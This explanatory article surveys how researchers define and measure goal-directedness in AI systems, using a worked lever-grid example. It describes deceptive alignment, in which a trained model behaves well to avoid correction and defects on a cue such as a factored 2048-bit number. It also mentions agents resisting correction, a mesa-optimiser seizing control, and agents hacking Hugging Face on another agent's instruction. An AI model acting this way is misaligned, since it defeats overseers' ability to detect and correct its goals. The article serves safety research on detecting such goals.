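# Defining agency in AI systems independently of the environment

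## Why define agency without reference to an environment?

In artificial intelligence research, an agent is a system that acts in pursuit of a goal. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) summarises the usual view of agency in biology, philosophy and the study of complex systems as, roughly, a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. However, *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), an experimental study, reports a "lack of consensus in the field" over how to define agency and autonomy. It adopts Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definition, under which agents can carry out increasingly complex and impactful goal-directed actions, in several domains, with limited external control.

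Goal-directedness, the degree to which the pursuit of some goal explains a system's behaviour, is the part of agency that matters most for safety. A capable system that pursues a goal its developers never intended may also resist their attempts to correct it, which a merely faulty system will not do. Developers would therefore like to measure goal-directedness before they release a system. But they can observe the system only in the situations they have put it in, and a goal may not affect its behaviour until it has an opportunity to pursue that goal. Dormant goals, which affect behaviour only in situations absent from training, are the main reason several researchers have looked for a definition of agency that does not depend on any single environment.

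### Policies, environments and goals

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, give the basic terms in a very general form. At each step the system produces an action and its surroundings return an input. The record of all actions and inputs so far is the history. The system's policy, written $\pi$, is the rule that gives a probability to each possible next action for every history. The environment, written $\mu$, is everything outside the system that receives its actions and returns its inputs, and formally it gives a probability to each possible next input. A utility function $u$ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each history and so represents a goal. Together the three fix how well the policy does by that goal:

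$$V_u^{\mu,\pi}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k\ge 1}\gamma^{\,k-1}\,u(h_k)\right]$$

Here $h_k$ is the history after $k$ steps, and the discount factor $\gamma \in [0, 1)$ makes later steps count for less. An observer can't observe $u$ directly, only what $\pi$ and $\mu$ produce together, and the same policy can have a high value in one environment and zero value in another.

Describing an environment by its states is often convenient. The transition function then gives the state that follows each state and action, or the probability of each possible next state. When a utility function scores single steps, researchers usually call it a reward function.

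A distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system met in training or testing and those it meets later. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, split one step of interaction into five components, any of which can change: the starting states, what the system observes, how its chosen action turns into an executed one, the transition function and the reward. The studies they surveyed each covered only some of these, and none tested a change in observation or in execution. In their gridworld experiments, no learning method did best under every kind of change. Strong performance under one shift is therefore poor evidence about performance under another, and harmless behavior under the shifts tested is likewise poor evidence that a system will stay harmless under others.

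### How training can produce a goal nobody chose

Developers do not write a modern AI system's behaviour by hand. They choose a score and a learning algorithm, which adjusts the system's parameters until its outputs score well. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) examines what happens when the trained system is itself an optimiser. The paper defines an optimiser as a system that is "internally searching through a search space" of outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside the system. The learning algorithm fits this definition and is called the base optimiser. The base objective is the criterion by which it selects among possible systems. If the trained model is also an optimiser, it is called a mesa-optimiser (from a Greek word for "below", as the opposite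 of "meta"), and the objective it uses to choose its outputs is the mesa-objective. "Mesa-optimiser" refers to the whole trained network, not to a separate system inside it.

Good results alone do not make something an optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very reliably but does not search for anything. The person who designed the cap had already done the searching.

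Why would training ever produce a mesa-optimiser? One of their reasons is brevity. To get through one long maze, a system could store every turn, or it could store a general method for finding paths. If the maze is complicated enough, the method takes less space to write down, so a learning algorithm with a bias toward short programs might find it even though training contained a single maze. Another reason is variety. Suppose a task has $N$ different instances, each of which needs its own policy, and measure optimisation in bits, one for every halving of the set of candidates. The base optimiser has $P$ bits to spend. A model that does $x$ bits of its own searching in each instance costs $f(x)$ bits to find, and the remainder goes on tuning, spread across all the instances. The best choice of $x$ is then

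$$x^*=\arg\max_x\left[\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x\right]$$

As $N$ grows, the first term shrinks and the second does not, which favours models that do their own search. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, and it is best read as a reason to expect some pressure towards such models. Researchers dispute whether networks trained so far contain such a search.

The danger is that a system may learn a different objective from the one it was trained on. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a system trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In those mazes, reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the system may competently pursue the red objects instead. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) states that the two objectives only have to agree on the training data, and that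 a mismatch can arise in any flexible model trained by gradient descent, including one trained to predict the next word.

More training of the same sort does not remove the problem. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result about honesty. No training strategy that gives feedback only on behaviour is guaranteed to produce a system that reports its actual beliefs, even if all the feedback is correct. The system may instead learn to give the answers its evaluators would judge true.

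In the worst case, a mesa-optimiser has a model of its own training and behaves well to keep its objective from being changed. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. A slight cue could lead it to stop behaving well. Their examples are a longer run than usual, access to more memories, and the appearance of something too hard to compute during training, such as the factors of a famous 2048-bit number.

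"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) acknowledges that there was "no general and precise definition" of "optimizer", and that this, together with how little anyone could learn from a network's internals, would make it hard to tell whether a given model was a mesa-optimiser. The definition it does give relies mainly on the terms "search" and "explicitly represented", and neither is precise when the system is a few billion numerical weights.

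### Three policies on a grid

A 5×5 grid gives a precise example of the difficulty. Its cells are labelled (column, row), from (1,1) at the bottom left to (5,5) at the top right. The system starts at (1,1). At each step, it receives a picture of the whole grid and chooses one of five actions: up, down, left, right or stay. If it tries to move into a wall or off the edge, it stays where it was. The training grids have various arrangements of walls but never a lever, and each move loses the system a little reward. Training could end in any of three policies, all of which keep the system in its starting cell throughout.

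After training, a lever appears at (5,5). The idle policy still stays put. The reflex policy follows a memorised sequence of four moves up and then four to the right, regardless of the walls. The seeking policy takes a shortest path to the lever around any walls, and stays put if the walls block every path.

| Situation | Idle policy | Reflex policy | Seeking policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, no lever | stays at (1,1) | stays at (1,1) | stays at (1,1) |
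| Lever; walls from (2,1) to (2,4) | stays at (1,1) | reaches the lever in 8 moves | reaches the lever in 8 moves |
| Lever; walls from (1,2) to (4,2) | stays at (1,1) | ends at (5,1), four cells short | reaches the lever in 8 moves |

In Wibowo and colleagues' terms, the lever's arrival is a shift in the starting states, while rewiring the controls so that "left" moved the system right would be a shift in the transition function.

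Any score that depends only on behaviour in training must be the same for all three policies. They choose the same action after every history that training can produce, so they generate the same histories with the same probabilities. Refining the score or collecting more training grids would not distinguish them. A test with a lever helps, but one such test may not be enough, because the reflex and seeking policies make the same eight moves when the walls are in column 2.

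Existing measures behave as this argument predicts. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) score a system by how well the hypothesis that it optimises a given utility function predicts its actions. They prove that the score is zero for any utility function the system cannot affect. When the training grid has no lever, no action affects whether the system reaches one, so the seeking policy scores zero for lever-seeking, the same as the idle policy. MacDermott and colleagues note that the score applies only to the situations where it was measured, and they warn against treating a lack of evidence for goal-directedness as evidence that a system is not goal-directed.

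### For and against independence

*Joar questions* argues that the "agenticity" of a reward function should not depend on the environment at all. It is a notebook from SPAR, a programme in which newcomers to AI safety research work with a mentor, and it responds to the mentor's question about whether agenticity should depend on the transition function. The notebook argues that, for any reward function, someone can find one environment where it produces no agentic behaviour and another where it produces a great deal. Because that difference reflects the circumstances, a measure tied to one environment would measure "environmental fitness", or how well the function and that environment suit each other. The notebook also argues that a useful definition has to identify dangerous systems in advance, since a mesa-optimiser that had shown no agentic behaviour might seize control in some particular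 situation and do harm.

The practical reason is the stronger of the two. The grid supports it, because a definition that groups the seeking policy with the idle one doesn't do what developers need it to do. The first argument supports a weaker conclusion than the notebook draws from it. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, so fragility doesn't depend on the glass's actual history, but nobody can define "fragile" without mentioning falls and knocks. Agency could similarly be a disposition that a system has in every environment but shows only in some. The argument would then rule out defining agency by reference to a single environment, but not by reference to a range of environments.

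Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) take the opposing view in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, writing that "A goal is in part defined by the external environment." They describe a mouse that has learned to look for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. Cheese is its goal because the yellow thing in its surroundings is cheese, which an inspection of the mouse alone would not reveal. Another of their examples resembles the grid without a lever. In a maze that contains no cheese, a mouse that wants cheese is indistinguishable from one that wanders at random, because every route is equally good. They see this as a problem for behavioural definitions, which, unless qualified, count any system as goal-directed toward anything it cannot influence.

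In both grid layouts that have a lever, it is in the top right corner, so "go to the lever" and "go to the top right corner whenever a lever is present" fit the seeking policy equally well. Moving the lever would separate those two goals but leave others tied. A more basic difficulty is that whether a policy reaches the lever depends on the transition function, which a list of inputs and actions does not contain. Suppose an engineer swaps the effects of "left" and "right", and a version of the seeking policy relies on the picture of the grid and learns nothing from failed moves. With the walls in row 2, it outputs "right" at (1,1), bumps against the left edge, and repeats this forever, even though its rule from inputs to actions has not changed.

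A definition of agency that refers to no environment is hard to defend, at least for a policy considered alone, and a definition that refers to only one environment misses goals that are dormant there. The main question is which environments should count. Requiring a system to look goal-directed in at least one environment is too weak, because anyone can invent an environment that rewards staying put, and a policy that does nothing would then qualify. Requiring it to look goal-directed in every environment is too strong, because no system does so where its actions change nothing.

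### Five meanings of independence

Researchers have gone between these extremes by different routes, and "independent of the environment" means something different on each.

Defining agency without reference to an environment can mean treating it as a property of the whole policy. A policy in the sense of Orseau and colleagues covers every possible history, including those that never occur, so it specifies what the system would do on a grid with a lever even while the system sits still on a grid without one. Anyone who had the complete policies could tell the three apart before a lever was installed, but in practice nobody can list the complete policy of a large system. Fitting goals to a policy is also a problem, because any system perfectly optimises the goal of doing whatever it does, as Hubinger and colleagues illustrate with a bottle cap. A definition of this sort therefore needs some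 way to discount goals that merely restate the policy.

It can also mean that agency lies in how a system responds when the consequences of its actions change. In a post from their series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who turns on his sprinkler because it makes the grass green. If someone replaced the grass with a kind that needed less water, he would probably water it less. The evidence that he has a goal is that his policy depends on what his actions bring about. Friedl and colleagues build this idea into their definition of an agent as a map from each change in the environment to the policy the system would adopt. Their example is a system that answers questions about the weather. When it learns that the wind gauge has jammed at "no wind", a capable system stops repeating the reading and infers the wind from other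 measurements. On the grid, the matching test would be to disconnect the lever, let the system know, and see whether the seeking policy still makes the trip. Its detours round walls don't show whether it would, because the walls were in its input all along and one fixed policy covers every layout.

A third route is to score the policy in many environments and take a weighted average, so that no single environment determines the result. Suppose that one grid in a hundred contains a lever, that the lever is always reachable, and that the memorised sequence works on a tenth of those grids. The seeking policy then reaches a lever on 1% of all grids, the reflex policy on 0.1% and the idle policy on none. This ranks the three policies correctly, but the weights determine the size of the gaps. If lever grids get no weight, all three policies tie, as they did in training.

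The notebook instead treats agency as a property of the goal itself, based on whether a reward function calls for agentic behaviour, without reference to any policy or environment. "Reach the lever" seems to be such a goal, while "do not move" does not. The notebook's definition combines curiosity with influence over the future. *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026) presents the same definition as a way to detect mesa-optimisers. Developers cannot use a score for goals to assess a trained system until they know which goal the system has, and the training behaviour of the three policies on the grid does not reveal their goals.

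Finally, agency can be a property of the internal computation. Hubinger and colleagues take this view of optimisers, holding that whether a system is one depends on the algorithm it runs and not on its inputs and outputs. A lookup table shows how this differs from treating agency as a property of the whole policy. With the start and the lever fixed in their corners, each of the other 23 cells can hold a wall or not, which gives $2^{23}$, or 8,388,608, layouts. A table with one stored path per layout would reproduce the seeking policy's journeys from that corner exactly, without any search. On Hubinger and colleagues' account, such a table can never be a mesa-optimiser. Judged only by its policy, it is as agentic as a system that plans each route afresh, and someone worried about the lever has equal reason to worry about both.

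Whether a definition of agency depends on the observer is a separate question from whether it depends on the environment. Abel and colleagues argue that any measurement of agency depends on a reference frame, a set of choices the observer makes about where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which variables show that it is the source of its actions, what counts as meaningful pursuit of a goal, and what counts as adapting. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° can be described as having the goal of doing so, and its behaviour alone cannot rule that description out. Orseau and colleagues likewise call the choice between agent and device (a system best described by a direct rule from inputs to outputs) "observer-relative", because it depends on what the observer already knows. Rajcic and Søgaard go further and argue that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure,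 only a sign of how well a formal model fits a system.

A definition can be independent in one of these respects but not the other. Two observers could agree on every choice Abel and colleagues list and still get different scores for a grid with a lever and a grid without one. A definition based on the whole policy would give the same result after the lever was added, but that result could still depend on how plausible each observer found the candidate goals beforehand. The two questions are connected because the observer's choice of system boundary determines what counts as the environment. The engineer who swapped the effects of "left" and "right" altered the system if the observer counts the motor that carries them out as part of it. Otherwise, the engineer altered the environment and left the policy unchanged.

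## Can behaviour alone separate an agent from a device?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that an observer may attribute a goal to a system whenever doing so helps to predict its behaviour. He called this the intentional stance. The observer treats the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and works out what such an agent would do next. An observer can also take the physical stance and predict from the laws of physics and the system's construction. Both stances can apply to the same object, and which one an observer prefers depends on how accurate the predictions are and how much effort they take.

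Orseau and colleagues borrow three examples from Dennett. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws give directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's go-playing program, is at the other extreme from the stone and plays go at a high level even without any search. A mechanical description of it is mostly a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win at go" is short and predicts a good deal. On this view a purely reactive system can count as an agent, although Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser would exclude it.

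*Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, considers the intentional stance increasingly useful for describing AI agents, but adds that a mathematical treatment would need definitions of goal and belief precise enough to measure. Several researchers have tried to give such a definition of goal using behaviour alone.

### Two explanations of the same moves

Orseau and colleagues use probabilities to choose whether to treat a system as a device or an agent. An observer records the system's inputs $x_1,\dots,x_T$ and actions $y_1,\dots,y_T$, then calculates how probable those actions would be if the system were a device and how probable they would be if it were an agent.

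If it is a device, some direct rule $d$ gives the probability of each action from the history. The observer doesn't know which rule, and so averages over a set of them, with a prior weight $w_d$ for each:

$$M_d(y_{1:T}\mid x_{1:T})=\sum_d w_d\, d(y_{1:T}\mid x_{1:T})$$

If it is an agent, the observer supposes that it has some utility function $u$ and works out which actions were best for $u$ at each step. Agents make mistakes, so the model takes a best action with probability $1-\epsilon$ and some other action with probability $\epsilon$. The observer does not know $\epsilon$ either. Averaging over every value from 0 to 1 gives

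$$\pi_u(y_{1:T}\mid x_{1:T})=\frac{1}{(T+1)\binom{T}{T^+}}\prod_{k\ \text{best}}\frac{1}{|Y_k^*|}\prod_{k\ \text{not best}}\frac{1}{|Y|-|Y_k^*|}$$

where $T^+$ is the number of steps on which the system took a best action, $|Y|$ is the number of actions available and $|Y_k^*|$ is the number of equally good best actions at step $k$. A weighted average over the candidate goals gives $M_g=\sum_u w_u\pi_u$. With a prior of one half on each hypothesis, Bayes' rule becomes

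$$P(\text{agent}\mid x_{1:T},y_{1:T})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}$$

The environment matters here because it determines which actions were best. An observer with the wrong transition function would count the wrong ones.

Orseau and colleagues tested this by steering a triangle around a gridworld with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent hypothesis had four candidate goals, one for each balloon. The device hypothesis covered rules that used only the type of cell in front of the triangle and its last move. This gives 24 possible contexts and about $10^{14}$ deterministic rules, and the calculation also allowed for noisy versions. The scores below are negative log-likelihoods, so a lower score means a better explanation, and a gap of $g$ between the columns means odds of $e^g$ to 1.

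| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have done | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Followed the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Changed its target partway | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

Most of these agree with intuition. The direct trip favours an agent by about 940 to 1, and even the triangle that took nearly twice as long as necessary comes out as an agent, because few simple rules would have got it to such an awkward spot. Wall-following is more interesting, since a person might well describe it as wanting to avoid walls. "Turn right when there is a wall in front" predicts it far better than any of the four balloons does. (Orseau and colleagues print 17.24 as the cost of the agent explanation here, although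 their two scores differ by 25.46. The verdict is the same.)

The last two rows need more care. The agent score of 30.30 comes from a model that lets an agent switch goals occasionally. Without goal switching, the agent score was 92.14, and the same trajectory would have counted as a device's. Guessing blindly among four moves for 100 steps gives a score of $100\ln 4$, or 138.6, so neither hypothesis predicted the random walk better than chance. The calculation still gives a probability of 0.92 that the system is a device, because it includes only those two hypotheses.

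Equal priors are also less neutral than they look, since the weights within each hypothesis can decide the result. The most general choice is to admit every computable rule and assign a weight of $2^{-\ell}$ to a rule that takes $\ell$ bits to write down. But one of those rules is an interpreter that can run any agent, so describing an agent as a device never takes more than a fixed number of extra bits. Orseau and colleagues consider a prior that also penalises computation time, but then the agent hypothesis is not penalised for the time it spends planning, and "everything may look like an agent". They suggest doubling the length penalty on goals, which may be sensible but is the observer's choice.

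The lever grid shows how much the odds can depend on the list of devices. Suppose that the only candidate goal is to reach the lever, and that the devices know the cell in front and the last move, as before. (The edge counts as a wall, and the first move is a context of its own.) With the walls in column 2, there is only one shortest path, and a system that follows it takes the best action eight times out of eight. The formulas give a likelihood of 1/9 for an agent and 1/65,625 for a device, so the odds are about 7,300 to 1 that the system is an agent. The reflex policy makes these same eight moves. With the walls in row 2, the reflex policy bumps into a wall four times before moving right four times, and the odds become 3.3 to 1 in favour of a device. No device on the list can count its own steps, so none can represent a memorised sequence, and on the first layout the formulas attribute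 memorised moves to the goal of reaching the lever. An observer whose list included step-counting rules would get different odds from the same eight moves.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

A high probability that a system is an agent means that the evidence is clear, not that the system pursues its goal strongly. MacDermott and colleagues, who also start from Dennett, wanted to treat goal pursuit as a matter of degree. Their score measures how much better a given goal predicts a policy than random guessing does.

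For this they need to know what behaviour a utility function $U$ predicts, without assuming that the system is any good at maximising it. They use the principle of maximum entropy: among all the policies that achieve a certain expected utility, choose the most random one, because any other would build in assumptions that nobody has justified. Take a single decision $d$ made in a situation $s$. The observer maximises the entropy $-\mathbb{E}[\log\pi(d\mid s)]$ while holding the expected utility at a chosen level. Solving this with a Lagrange multiplier $\beta$ makes $\log\pi(d\mid s)$ equal to $\beta U(d,s)$ plus a constant for each situation, so that

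$$\pi_\beta(d\mid s)=\frac{\exp(\beta\,U(d,s))}{\sum_{d'}\exp(\beta\,U(d',s))}$$

The multiplier $\beta$ measures competence. The policy is random when $\beta$ is zero, settles on the best action as $\beta$ grows, and favours lower $U$ when $\beta$ is negative. For a series of decisions, a "soft" value replaces $U$ in the formula. This value is the immediate utility plus a smoothed maximum of what can follow. MacDermott and colleagues prove that in a Markov decision process, where the next state depends only on the current state and action, exactly one maximum entropy policy exists for each attainable level of utility, and it has this form.

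The score uses whichever $\beta$ predicts the observed policy $\pi$ best, and subtracts the accuracy of a random guess:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log\pi_\beta(D\mid S)-\log\frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right]$$

The sum runs over the decisions $D$, and $|D|$ is the number of options in each.

In the paper's example, a mouse starts in the middle of a grid with cheese to its left or right. It can smell which side the cheese is on, and goes towards it with probability 0.8. Let $U$ be $+1$ for getting the cheese and $-1$ for missing it. The best-fitting policy must also choose the cheese with probability 0.8, which requires $e^{\beta}/(e^{\beta}+e^{-\beta})=0.8$ and so $\beta=\log 2$. The average log-probability this policy assigns to the mouse's moves is $0.8\log 0.8+0.2\log 0.2=-0.50$. Choosing at random would give $\log\tfrac12=-0.69$, and the mouse's score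 is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score the maximum, 0.69.

Three propositions establish that the measure behaves sensibly. The first is that replacing $U$ with $aU+b$, for any nonzero $a$, doesn't change the score, because $\beta$ adjusts to compensate. This matters because $U$ and $2U$ represent the same preferences. If $\beta$ were fixed at 1, a mouse that always takes the cheese would seem more predictable under $2U$ (an average log-probability of −0.018) than under $U$ (−0.13). Since $a$ can be negative, a mouse that runs away from the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, the same as one that takes it 80% of the time. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they think such consistent failure is no accident either, and mention that anyone who dislikes it can give a negative score to policies that do worse than random.

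The second proposition puts the score between zero, which a completely random policy gets, and $\sum_D\log|D|$, which a policy gets if it is the only best one or the only worst one. Longer tasks therefore allow higher scores, so raw scores from tasks of different sizes can't be compared. The third proposition is that a system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect. Every policy then achieves the same utility, and the most random of them is the uniform policy, which is also the baseline that the score measures improvement over.

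The goal to test for is often unknown, so the score is the highest that any utility function in a chosen class achieves. The class has to exclude goals that merely restate the policy, so MacDermott and colleagues remark that scoring a language model for goals about its own text would reveal very little. They define goals over other variables, such as the state of a grid. A related worry is that a constant utility function is compatible with anything a system does. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) points out that such an explanation makes no useful predictions, although it makes no false ones, and the entropy measure already gives it a score of zero.

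Another theorem concerns long-term goals. If a system's decisions can influence a later outcome only through an earlier state, then the system scores at least as high for goals about the earlier state as for goals about the later outcome. An agent with a goal for next week will therefore look at least as goal-directed about tomorrow, so a tester can detect its goal-directedness without waiting a week. This works only while the system is acting on the goal, and would not reveal a dormant one.

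### CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The system starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, which is worth 10 points. It loses 10 points on the cliff that runs along the top row between these corners, and 1 point on every other square. Wind blows the system one extra square upwards with probability 0.3. They computed one score for the environment's reward function and another for the best-fitting utility function they could find with a small neural network.

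The first experiment mixed a growing share $\varepsilon$ of random moves into a good policy. The scores for the actual reward and for the best-fitting utility function both fell towards zero, as they should. They were 2.4 and 26.1 at $\varepsilon=0.1$, and 0.20 and 2.9 at $\varepsilon=0.5$. The policies came from the environment's own reward function, yet another function predicted their moves far better. So a high score is good evidence that a policy is pursuing a goal, but rather poor evidence of which goal.

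The second experiment used optimal policies throughout and made the goal easier to reach by enlarging it.

| Squares in the goal | Score for the actual reward | Score for the best-fitting utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score in the middle column falls, although it rises slightly at the end. MacDermott and colleagues attribute the fall to the goal becoming easier, since reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of trying. The right-hand column stays high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares. A narrower goal made up of only those squares fits the policy just as well, and fewer policies would do well on that goal by chance.

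In the first row, the best-fitting function scored lower than the actual reward, though it should do at least as well if the network can represent that reward. MacDermott and colleagues explain that the search for a utility function can get stuck, so it guarantees only a lower limit on the true score. Even finding that limit requires running many policies in the environment, and they expect the computation may become intractable for large problems. A low score from the search could mean that the system has no goal, or that the search didn't find it.

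### Optimal for many goals

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) call a policy goal-directed if it is nearly optimal for many reward functions, especially sparse ones, which give a reward in only a few places. A sparse reward is a simple goal, and pursuing it usually requires planning several steps ahead. With this definition, they don't have to search for a particular goal.

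They compare ways of generating policies at random. One is to pick an action for every state blindly. Another is to pick a random reward for every transition and then take a policy that is optimal, or nearly so, for those rewards. A third does the same with rewards on only a few transitions. The goal-directedness of a policy $\pi_0$ is then a ratio, for example

$$G(\pi_0)=\frac{P(\pi_0\mid\text{optimal for random rewards})}{P(\pi_0\mid\text{picked blindly})}$$

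Nobody can compute these probabilities directly for a sizeable problem, but a classifier can estimate their ratio. It is trained on equal numbers of policies generated by each method and learns to tell them apart. If it gives a probability $p$ that $\pi_0$ came from the rewards, Bayes' rule gives $G(\pi_0)=p/(1-p)$. A policy that the classifier considers equally likely to have come from either method has $G=1$, and one that it assigns to the rewards with probability 0.9 has $G=9$. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that this resembles Orseau and colleagues' method, with blindly picked policies in place of devices.

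Xu and Rivera tested the idea on 10,000 random environments with ten states and four actions, where every action was deterministic and every state had an action that left it unchanged. The best single clue to a policy's origin was whether it stayed in the same state. Policies optimal for some reward did so less often, and they visited states with more exits. Other researchers had linked both features to power-seeking, so Xu and Rivera take this as a sign that their ratio measures something relevant. But the classifiers could not separate policies made for sparse rewards from those made for dense ones. In environments with less structure, optimal policies were spread almost evenly over all possible policies, which leaves a classifier little to detect.

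The most revealing experiment used Taxi, a standard test problem in which a cab has to deliver a passenger. Xu and Rivera took policies trained on the task and, wherever a policy would stay in the same state, replaced its action half of the time with one that moved. Their classifiers rated the altered policies as more goal-directed than the originals. Xu and Rivera found this surprising and describe these tests as inconclusive. The result suggests that the classifiers had learned to detect frequent movement, which often accompanies the pursuit of a goal but isn't the same thing. On the lever grid, a classifier of that kind would make its worst mistake with the seeking policy, which in training stays as still as the idle one.

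### Objections from two mice and a black hole

The sharpest criticism of all these methods comes from Rajcic and Søgaard. The third proposition seems to answer their example of a mouse in a maze without cheese, since it gives the mouse a score of zero. They reply that zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get in that maze, so every behaviour is equally goal-directed towards the missing cheese. Their arithmetic is right, but the score measures evidence, and a tie at zero means there is no evidence either way. This is a fair defence of the measure, but a developer still can't tell from the score whether the mouse is seeking cheese.

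Rajcic and Søgaard also consider a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. Its moves do have effects, so they doubt whether the third proposition covers this case. But the reasoning behind the proposition still applies. If both moves lead to the same utility, that is the only attainable level, the most random policy that attains it is the uniform one, and the score is again zero. Their stronger argument is that the answer depends on how the modeller describes the outcomes. If falling in from the left and from the right count as different outcomes, the mouse may turn out to strongly prefer one of them.

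Granularity, or how specifically to describe a goal, is a harder problem. A mouse heading for a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it might not go if it could only eat the cheese tomorrow. Any description of a goal can take one more condition, and Rajcic and Søgaard see no general way to tell which version a system is pursuing. The CliffWorld results support them, because the narrow goal and the broad one both explained the same journeys. MacDermott and colleagues can answer that they set out to measure how far a system is pursuing some goal, and leave identifying the goal to other methods. That is enough for some purposes, but a developer deciding whether to release a system needs to know whether it is after the lever or the corner.

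Rajcic and Søgaard's last group of objections concerns settings with more than one agent. If two mice in a grid each choose a direction while watching the other, their decisions depend on each other. The causal diagram then contains a loop, which the method of MacDermott and colleagues doesn't allow. If the mice are competing, one may move away from the cheese as a bluff, and the other has to guess whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the methods for such problems either severely restrict the possible intentions or need computations that grow exponentially.

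If each mouse reacts to the other's previous move, the loop disappears, which solves part of the problem. An observer can then treat the second mouse's policy as part of the first mouse's environment and give the first mouse an ordinary score. That score holds only for that second mouse, because one with a different policy would make the environment different.

Jørgensen and colleagues show that the predictive approach also works for many agents at once, at least in a simple case. They simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, in which citizens voted on how much pollution to allow. They then changed what the citizens wanted. When countries adopted the median vote, a model that treated each country as a single agent predicted the new pollution levels with a total error of 0.142, against 1.248 for a forecast that ignored the change. Under a more elaborate system designed to make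 honest voting worthwhile, the errors were 0.062 and 1.254. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for everyone, treating the countries as agents did worse than ignoring the change, with errors of 5.077 and 4.645. By Dennett's standard, a country can therefore be an agent under one voting system and not under another, even with the same citizens.

Goals can also pass between systems. *Math for AI safety* describes an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents set about hacking the site Hugging Face, a goal that another AI agent had given them. MacDermott and colleagues can handle a system that takes its goal from an instruction by including the instruction among the variables that the utility function can refer to. Otherwise the system's goal will seem to change from one day to the next. But someone has to think of including the instruction, and MacDermott and colleagues admit that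 the score can be misleadingly low when the variable that matters is missing.

Mistaken beliefs cause a separate difficulty. The entropy measure accounts only for incompetence that looks like noise around the best action. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) casts doubt on whether such assumptions hold for agents built from language models, and cites a proof by Bellot and colleagues that gaps between a system's world model and the real environment strictly limit what an observer can infer about its goals. On the lever grid with "left" and "right" swapped, an observer who knew about the swap would find almost no sign that the seeking policy's goal was the lever, while one who shared the system's mistaken belief would recognise the goal at once.

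MacDermott and colleagues name the choice of variables as one of their main caveats, so they would probably accept much of Rajcic and Søgaard's conclusion that such scores are not objective. They suggest that examining a system's internals might avoid the problem. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt this. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier given the raw weights could not identify which task a network had learned. This evidence is limited, because a goal that is hard to read from a network's weights may be easier to read from its activity while it works. Rajcic and Søgaard propose watching systems in realistic simulations and studying how goal-directed behaviour arises, which leaves open which situations to simulate.

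### The score on the lever grid

Let a trial on the lever grid last eight decisions, and let the utility be 1 if the system ends on the lever and 0 otherwise. Without a lever, all three policies score 0, which follows from the third proposition. They can still score above 0 for other goals. If bumping into the edge carries the same penalty as moving, staying put is the only best action in training, and all three score the maximum of $\log 5$, or about 1.61, per decision for the goal of avoiding that penalty.

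When there is a lever and the walls are in column 2, only one path reaches the lever in time. At each step the seeking policy takes the only best action out of five, so it too scores $\log 5$ per decision, or 12.88 over the whole trial. The reflex policy makes the same moves and scores the same. The idle policy scores about 0.000003, slightly above zero because never reaching the lever is very slight evidence of avoiding it. With the walls in row 2, the seeking policy scores 12.88 again, but the reflex policy drops to the idle policy's level. Without walls, the seeking policy's score falls to 8.63, because there are 70 shortest paths and an observer who knows the goal can't tell which one it will take.

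| Situation | Idle policy | Reflex policy | Seeking policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, no lever | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lever, walls in column 2 | about 0 | 12.88 | 12.88 |
| Lever, walls in row 2 | about 0 | about 0 | 12.88 |

The entropy measure can separate the three policies using only two layouts with a lever, and it needs no list of devices. Someone still had to suspect that the lever mattered and include it. In the earlier mix, where one grid in a hundred has a lever, the seeking policy averages 0.13 instead of 12.88, assuming each lever grid has a single shortest path. MacDermott and colleagues note that the score holds only for the situations sampled, so two policies that differ only in their first action can get very different scores if that action leads them into different parts of the environment. They suggest that deliberately changing the environment might separate true goals from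 those that happen to fit, but leave this to future work.

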